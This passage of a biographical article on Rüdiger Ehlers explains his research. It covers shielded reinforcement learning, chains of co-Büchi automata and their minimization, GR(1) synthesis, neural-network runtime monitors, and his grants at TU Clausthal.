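In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a reward after each, and gradually learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high total reward. While learning, it also tries dangerous actions. Penalizing accidents does not prevent this, since the agent has to cause some accidents to learn about the penalty.

Ehlers first worked on this problem with Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015). They assume that engineers know the rules of a task but not the reward. They use Slugs to compute a permissive strategy, which allows the agent several actions at a time, all compatible with the rules. The agent then learns which of these actions earn the most reward, assuming worst-case behavior from its environment.

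For simple safety rules, this finds the best policy that obeys them. It may not find the best policy for goals that the agent must reach again and again, because such goals may have no most permissive strategy. In one test, a robot on a 3 by 3 grid had to keep returning to either of two corners, but it earned its reward for standing diagonally opposite another robot. With the permissive strategy from Slugs, its reward reached 5.74. Wen and colleagues then replaced the goal with a limit on the number of moves between visits. A limit of 4 raised the reward to 8.09 and a limit of 20 to 9.86, but learning time rose from 10 to 276 seconds.

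The method also requires a detailed model of the whole task and does not work with function approximation, such as a neural network in place of a table of values, so it cannot be used for complex tasks.

### How a shield works

Topcu and Ehlers found a more practical approach with Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and Scott Niekum. Their *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018, leaves the agent unchanged and adds a shield, a small synthesized system that stops unsafe actions. Bloem, Könighofer and two others had already proposed shields for ordinary reactive systems in 2015.

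The paper's main example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and should learn to save energy, but nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In LTL, with one step per second, half of this rule is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

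The designers also need an abstraction, a rough model of what the environment can do. In this one, 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. It leaves out energy because energy doesn't affect safety.

The method turns the specification into a safety automaton, which enters an error state as soon as the agent breaks a rule. The abstraction is also an automaton, with an error state for events it excludes, such as the level jumping by ten litres in a second. Together they form a safety game in which the environment picks the next observation and the agent picks the action. The agent loses if it breaks a rule while the environment still behaves as the abstraction allows. For the tank, this game has 602 positions. Solving it gives the winning region, which is the set of positions from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield allows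 exactly the actions that keep the game in this region.

The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add six litres if nobody draws water, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100 before the valve may close. The shield also stops the agent from closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres, since three litres could drain out before the valve may open again. Between these levels, the agent can take any action that respects the three-second rule.

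Designers can put the shield before or after the agent. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after the agent checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe, which also works for an agent that was trained without the shield. If the agent submits a ranking of actions, the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. Designers can penalize the agent for unsafe choices or give it the reward for the replacement. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training, because the final policy may still contain unsafe choices.

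### Why the shield is safe and no stricter than necessary

Like any controller that wins a safety game, the shield is safe because every position in the winning region has an action that keeps the game in that region. The shield can therefore always provide such an action, and the agent can break a rule only if the environment has first behaved in a way the abstraction does not allow.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation in finitely many steps while behaving consistently with the abstraction. In an environment where every finite sequence of events allowed by the abstraction has some chance of happening, the blocked action would risk a violation however well the agent behaved afterwards. The only information available to the shield is the abstraction and the events so far,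 so it cannot rule out such an environment and has to block the action.

If the agent can see the shield's state, the shield and the environment together form an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Algorithms guaranteed to find an optimal policy for such problems therefore keep that guarantee when a shield is used.

The experiments covered five tasks:

| Task | What the shield prevents | Time to compute | Result with shield |
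|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | Hitting walls, staying too long on a bomb | 2 s | No violations, faster learning |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | Hitting walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | No violations, best path found in one variant |
| Simulated car | Hitting walls | 2 s | No crashes, faster learning |
| Atari game *Seaquest* | Running out of oxygen, surfacing too early | – | No violations, similar score |
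| Water tank | Overflowing, running dry, switching too soon | Under 1 s | Best policy found sooner |

The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. On the larger grid, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. Shields were quick to compute and often helped learning. The tests give less evidence of how hard it is to build an abstraction for a real machine, because the grid models were exact and the *Seaquest* shield read its inputs directly from the simulator.

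### The problem of the abstraction

The main objection to shielding is that its guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the abstraction assumes. If a burst pipe lets in five litres per second, the tank can overflow despite the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach but argue that it is unavoidable, because when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, nobody can tell which actions are safe without knowing something about that environment. They add that the model can be rough and is worth the effort because it improves learning.

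Later researchers have tried to reduce how much designers must know in advance. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a train that must stop before a certain point, although exactly how strongly it responds to its controls is unknown. The shield starts with cautious assumptions about the brakes. As measurements narrow the uncertainty, it lets the train accelerate in more situations. An expert still has to specify the form of the equations and prove the shield safe for all values within the bounds.

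In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use data to estimate ranges that very likely contain the environment's true probabilities, then build a shield that is safe for every value in those ranges. In their experiments, these shields kept the agent safe in unknown environments, while shields based on single estimates sometimes failed. However, the data must be collected from earlier runs or a simulator before the shield can be used. These methods make a model easier to obtain but still need one, which is consistent with the reply from 2017.

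The original kind of shield blocks every action that could lead to disaster, however unlikely, so when some risk is unavoidable it may block almost everything. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that a shield that tolerates a limited risk cannot keep both of the original guarantees, which are safety and permissiveness (not interfering with agents that are already safe). Their example amounts to a coin toss that sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one, where the highest acceptable risk of death is 50%. An agent that takes the fatal door only after heads stays within the limit, and so does one that takes it only after tails. A shield that never interferes with either agent must leave both fatal doors open, but then an agent that always chooses the fatal door would certainly die. Heck and colleagues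 therefore construct shields that keep the safety guarantee and provide a weaker form of permissiveness.

Könighofer, Bloem and three other researchers also returned to the subject in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which reviews the method's advantages and drawbacks for the general computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

### Several agents at once

By 2021, when he was at TU Clausthal, Ehlers had helped extend shielding to groups of agents. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) first tried a single shield that checks the actions of all agents together and changes as few of them as possible. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Two robots with five possible moves each have 25 joint moves, and four have 625. On their grid maps, they could not compute such a shield for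 more than two robots.

They then divided the map into areas and gave each its own shield. A robot can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it. Otherwise, it stays where it is. In two tests with four agents over 20,000 training episodes, agents without shields collided about 207 times in the first and 14,419 times in the second, while agents with shields never collided. In the second test, the shields also lowered the reward. When the penalty for collisions was raised instead, agents using one common learning algorithm still collided, and on two of the four grid maps they gave up on reaching their targets to avoid the penalty.

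ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had to divide the maps by hand. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling instead divide the shielding by agent, and one agent's shield can rely on guarantees from other agents' shields.

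## Professor at TU Clausthal since 2019

Ehlers moved to TU Clausthal in May 2019 as professor of embedded systems, the small computers that control machines and household devices. In a note to students on TU Clausthal's website, he describes his field as methods for building embedded systems that are correct by construction, especially ones with machine-learned components.

He heads the research group Automating CPS Design, which works on cyber-physical systems (CPS), in which software controls physical processes. TU Clausthal lists the group's topics as reactive synthesis, runtime verification (checking a system while it runs) and quality assurance for neural networks. The group maintains Slugs, Planet and GUISynth, a framework that synthesizes user interface code for Android apps. Ehlers and Keerthi Adabala published a paper on this kind of synthesis in 2019. The DFG supported the work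 with €131,400 from 2021 to 2024, according to *Drittmittelfinanzierte Forschungsprojekte* (2024), TU Clausthal's list of external grants.

The group also works on the hard computational problems that arise in designing such systems. As an example, its poster *Research Group* shows two 2D barcodes with the same content, one with 52 black pixels and the other with only 27.

TU Clausthal's *Why would you do a PhD in the Automating CPS Design research group?* uses a project from Ehlers's time in Bremen to explain how the group combines theory and practice. If a robot has the same small chance of breaking down at every step, it will almost surely break down eventually, so every controller has zero probability of satisfying its specification forever. Maximizing this probability does not distinguish good controllers from bad ones. Ehlers, Salar Moarref and Ufuk Topcu (2016) therefore tried to capture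 how an engineer would think. Their controllers favor actions with a low risk of breakdown, but always plan as if the robot will reach its next goal.

In 2025 Ehlers won the university's teaching prize, which comes with €5,000 for teaching, for his course "Embedded Systems Engineering I". Students had nominated 22 professors. According to TU Clausthal's *Teaching Prize 2025 awarded to Prof. Rüdiger Ehlers* (2025), the course departs from the usual order by starting with practical work on microcontrollers and covering the theory later. Ehlers said that addressing students of computer science, electrical engineering and mechanical engineering together was a challenge because their prior knowledge differs widely.

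### The search for automata that are easy to minimize

Most of Ehlers's papers from 2025 are about automata theory, and their motivation comes from synthesis. A standard way to synthesize a controller from an LTL formula is to translate the formula into a deterministic parity automaton and solve a game on its states. Every transition of such an automaton has a number, called its colour, and the automaton accepts a word if the lowest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. (A word here is an infinite sequence of letters, such as the inputs and outputs of a system.)

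Larger automata make the game take longer to solve. For some formulas, a doubly exponential size is unavoidable, but translation tools also produce needlessly large automata for simple requirements. The tools rely on rules of thumb to shrink these automata because finding the smallest equivalent one is NP-hard, as Sven Schewe, one of the inventors of bounded synthesis, proved in 2010. Ehlers published a paper the same year on using a SAT solver to minimize deterministic Büchi automata, a simpler type.

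Twelve years later, the two found a way around the problem. *Natural Colors of Infinite Words* (Ehlers and Schewe, 2022) builds on an algorithm by Bader Abu Radi and Orna Kupferman that minimizes certain co-Büchi automata in polynomial time. These automata accept a word if some run takes rejecting transitions only finitely often, whereas the universal automata behind Unbeast require this of every run. They are also history-deterministic, which means that they may offer a choice of transitions, but it is always possible to choose using only the letters read so far and still accept every word in the automaton's language.

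Co-Büchi automata cannot represent every language (set of words). For example, none accepts exactly the words in which the letter *a* occurs infinitely often. Ehlers and Schewe therefore represent a language by a chain of co-Büchi automata (COCOA) A₁, …, Aₙ, each of which accepts fewer words than the one before. The colour of a word is the number of the last automaton that accepts it, or 0 if none does. The language consists of the words with an even colour.

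Many chains can represent the same language, so Ehlers and Schewe needed a rule that picks out one of them. They found it by asking what happens to a word when someone inserts finite pieces into it, possibly infinitely often. An insertion is allowed only if it does not change which continuations the language accepts from that point on. A word has natural colour 0 if it is in the language and insertions cannot take it out. It has colour 1 if it is outside and insertions either leave it outside or turn it into a word of colour 0. Higher colours continue the pattern, so the colour roughly counts how often insertions can move a word into or out of the language. (The full definition also lets one restrict the places for insertions in advance, which matters for some languages.)

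*How Concise Are Chains of co-Büchi Automata?* (Ehlers, 2026) gives an example of a language over the letters *a*, *b* and *c*. The language contains every word with infinitely many *a*'s. It also contains a word with finitely many *a*'s if, from some point on, every *b* is immediately followed by a *c*. But if the number of *a*'s is even, such a word must also have infinitely many *b*'s. Three automata represent this language. The table starts with c^ω, the word that consists only of *c*'s, and inserts more letters in each row.

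| Inserted | Example of the result | Accepted by | Colour | In the language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | cccc… | A₁, A₂, A₃ | 3 | No |
| Single *b*'s | bcbcbc… | A₁, A₂ | 2 | Yes |
| Pairs of *b*'s | bbbcbbbc… | A₁ | 1 | No |
| Pairs of *a*'s | aabbbcaabbbc… | None | 0 | Yes |

The word c^ω is outside the language because it has no *b*'s and zero *a*'s, which is an even number. Adding single *b*'s puts it in the language, but adding *bb* breaks the rule that a *c* must follow every *b*. Once there are infinitely many *a*'s, no insertion can remove them, so the word stays in the language. The *a*'s must be added in pairs, because a single *a* would make an even count odd and change which continuations are acceptable.

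The natural colours depend only on the language, so they determine a unique chain. Abu Radi and Kupferman's algorithm can minimize each automaton in this chain separately.

### How small the chains are

A chain is never much larger than a parity automaton for the same language. If the parity automaton has n states and c colours, the chain has at most c automata with at most n states each. Researchers already knew that chains could be exponentially smaller, because a single history-deterministic co-Büchi automaton can be exponentially smaller than a deterministic one.

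Ehlers shows that splitting a language into levels can save just as much, even if every automaton in the chain is deterministic. For every k, he constructs a language whose chain has k automata with two states each, while every deterministic parity automaton for it needs at least 2ᵏ states. For k = 20, that is 40 states against more than a million. The i-th automaton accepts a word if the letters x₁ to xᵢ, or the letters y₁ to yᵢ, occur only finitely often. It needs one bit of memory to detect when a word keeps switching between the two groups. A parity automaton has to store all k bits in its current state. Ehlers proves the lower bound by showing that, at each level, the parity automaton must contain two separate regions, each of which must contain two more, and so on.

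Combining two chains can remove this advantage. Engineers usually write a specification as a list of requirements that must all hold, so a natural approach is to build a small chain for each requirement, combine them one by one, and minimize after every step. Ehlers constructs two families of languages for which this fails. In the first, acceptance depends on whether each of k letters has occurred an even or odd number of times so far. The chain spreads this information over its levels, and each two-state automaton tracks one letter. The second family is defined the same way over other letters. When a word must belong to both languages, the colours change, and a single automaton in the new chain has to track k letters at once, which takes at least 2ᵏ states. The same can happen when a word must belong to at least one of the two languages.

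Parity automata for these languages already have 2ᵏ states before they are combined, so they never had this advantage. Ehlers says they grow polynomially when combined, but his explicit bound, 2^(4k²) · k^(2k), grows faster than any polynomial in 2ᵏ.

Even complementing a single chain, which means accepting exactly the words it rejects, can require exponentially more states. A parity automaton can be complemented by adding 1 to every colour, but in a chain, two words of the same colour may need different colours afterwards, one lower and one higher than before. Ehlers gives chains with 3k + 4 states in total for which the first automaton of the complement alone needs at least 2ᵏ states. He presented the other two results at the GandALF conference in September 2025 and added this one in the 2026 version of the paper.

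Ehlers built these worst cases for the purpose, so practical specifications may behave better, as they often do in LTL synthesis. But the examples rule out any general algorithm that combines or complements chains without exponential growth. All the examples rely on a small chain's ability to distinguish exponentially many situations that call for different continuations. Ehlers therefore suggests looking for a representation that lacks this ability but is still easy to minimize.

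### Rerailing automata and the limits of minimization

A chain consists of several automata, while standard synthesis algorithms expect one. *Rerailing Automata* (Ehlers, 2025) presents a single-automaton model that can express the same languages as a chain and can also be minimized in polynomial time.

A rerailing automaton can have several runs for the same word. The dominating colour of a run is the lowest colour that occurs in it infinitely often, and the automaton accepts the word if the highest dominating colour among these runs is even. It must also always be possible to put a run "back on track", meaning that however the run has begun, some continuation leads to a point after which every further choice gives the same dominating colour, and this colour is even exactly when the word is in the language.

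Every deterministic parity automaton meets these conditions, because it has only one run per word. A minimized rerailing automaton is therefore never larger than the smallest parity automaton for the same language. The minimized automaton may no longer be deterministic, so this result is consistent with the NP-hardness of minimizing parity automata. Rerailing automata have a more complicated rule for accepting words, but Ehlers shows that they can still replace parity automata for checking whether a specification is realizable, with only a minor change to the game.

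In the same year, *Characterizing the Polynomial-Time Minimizable ω-Automata* (Abu Radi and Ehlers, 2025) closed the last gaps in determining which of the established types of deterministic and history-deterministic automata can be minimized efficiently. The table gives the results for automata that, like those in COCOA, mark transitions instead of states as accepting or rejecting. A Büchi automaton accepts if a run takes accepting transitions infinitely often. In a weak automaton, a run cannot alternate forever between accepting and rejecting parts.

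| Acceptance | Deterministic | History-deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Co-Büchi | NP-complete (new) | Polynomial time |
| Büchi | NP-complete (new) | NP-complete (new) |
| Parity | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The proof uses a variant of the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks whether some path through a graph visits every vertex exactly once. Abu Radi and Ehlers turn a graph into a history-deterministic co-Büchi automaton that is as small as possible. For each vertex, it has a component in which a run can stay forever without taking a rejecting transition. A deterministic automaton for the same language has to connect these components in a loop, with one extra component to close it. Connecting two components needs no additional states if the graph has an edge between their vertices. A deterministic automaton of the same size therefore exists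 exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian path.

They also show how to build a larger deterministic automaton for the language in polynomial time. With a fast minimization algorithm, one could shrink that automaton and solve the path problem by comparing its size with that of the history-deterministic one. The result for history-deterministic Büchi automata follows by taking the complements of these languages.

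Unless P = NP, the automata that Abu Radi and Kupferman minimized are therefore the only type in the table beyond weak automata that can be minimized efficiently. Changing any one of their three properties (history-determinism, co-Büchi acceptance, marked transitions) makes minimization NP-hard. Abu Radi and Ehlers see this as another reason to build chains from these automata. Rerailing automata are not in the table because they accept words by a different rule.

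### Back to synthesis

COCOA's first application was to extend GR(1) synthesis. GR(1) synthesis is fast because it separates safety requirements from liveness requirements, which require something to keep happening. A slide by Ehlers and Khalimov gives an example with requests r and grants g. The safety part, G(r ∧ g → X ¬g), forbids a grant in the cycle after a granted request. It becomes part of a game graph that a tool can store in BDDs. The liveness part, GF r → GF g, requires infinitely many grants if there are infinitely many requests.

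The GR(1) algorithm does not work for specifications even slightly beyond GR(1), so engineers have to use much slower tools for full LTL. In *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis*, Ehlers and Khalimov (2024) handle such specifications by translating the liveness part into a chain of co-Büchi automata. For GF r → GF g, a word has natural colour 0 if it contains infinitely many grants, 1 if it contains infinitely many requests but finitely many grants, and 2 if it contains finitely many of both. These three colours correspond to the three nested levels of the formula that Slugs computes. A more complicated requirement gives a longer chain and a more deeply nested formula, but the algorithm can still evaluate it on the same game graph. Specifications in GR(1) form remain fast to solve, as do those with only a few parts outside it.

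Ehlers also returned to a complaint from his thesis, that synthesized controllers are hard to understand. His paper *Understanding Synthesized Reactive Systems Through Invariants* won a distinguished paper award at the 2024 Formal Methods symposium in Milan. According to TU Clausthal's *Distinguished Paper Award*, the paper presents a method for computing invariants, facts that hold for every correct implementation of a specification. These invariants document how a controller must behave to be correct.

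In the safety game with two clients, for instance, the system must serve both by the cycle after a request, but never both at once. Every correct controller therefore serves one of them in the same cycle as the request. This rule is not in the specification, but an engineer who connects the controller to a larger system or maintains it years later would want to know it. Slugs includes the method.

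### Monitoring systems that learn

The group holds that systems which adapt to their environment benefit greatly from machine learning, but that engineers often cannot use such systems without safety guarantees. Planet is meant to provide these guarantees before a system is in use, while a shield provides them during operation. Ehlers co-authored the 2022 survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*. Runtime enforcement covers methods, including shielding, that make a running system obey a formal specification.

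A monitor does less than a shield, since it only raises an alarm, but it can be useful where nobody can write a full specification, as in image recognition. The bibliography *Rüdiger Ehlers* includes the 2025 paper *Supporting a SOTIF Safety Argument by Activation Pattern Monitoring with Statistical Guarantees*. SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality", is an automotive standard for dangers that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera system failing to recognize a pedestrian in unusual clothing.

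An activation pattern records which nodes of a neural network are active for a given input. For ReLU nodes, these are the phases Planet searches through. A monitor can compare the pattern for a new image with previously observed patterns and warn the rest of the system if it is unfamiliar. Statistical guarantees are weaker than Planet's proofs, but a monitor only has to observe the network as it runs, so it can work with networks far too large to verify.

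The group's projects also include SafeWahr, a government-funded project on how autonomous vehicles perceive their surroundings. TU Clausthal's *Current Projects* describes a design with three monitors. One checks whether the developers considered the current situation, another whether the output of the AI-based perception is safe to use, and the last whether the driving function obeys its safety specification. If a monitor detects a violation, the vehicle keeps driving with restricted functions.

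### The Volkswagen Foundation grant

Ehlers's recent automata papers acknowledge funding from the Volkswagen Foundation, and the 2026 paper on COCOA names the foundation's Momentum programme. Momentum is for professors three to five years into their first tenured post. It funds the development of a whole professorship instead of a single research project, which may be why the money can also pay for automata theory.

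The Volkswagen Foundation's project database lists a Momentum grant that is probably Ehlers's. It provides €786,000 from October 2024 to September 2028 to a professor with a background in formal methods for embedded systems who wants to move towards sustainable computing. The project applies reactive synthesis to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. FPGAs are very efficient but hard to program. The plan is to synthesize "orchestrators", which coordinate the chip's data-processing parts but do not handle the data themselves.

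The database entry doesn't list an applicant, and its project number, 0070667, differs from the one in Ehlers's paper, 9C283. The grant is also missing from the institute's entries in the university's December 2024 list. However, Ehlers's group lists a Volkswagen Foundation project called "Formal Engineering Support for Field-Programmable Gate Arrays", which closely fits the description. Ehlers also co-supervised a March 2025 master's thesis on the subject, listed in TU Clausthal's *Student work*, about synthesizing a component that lets an FPGA exchange data over AXI, a standard type of connection.
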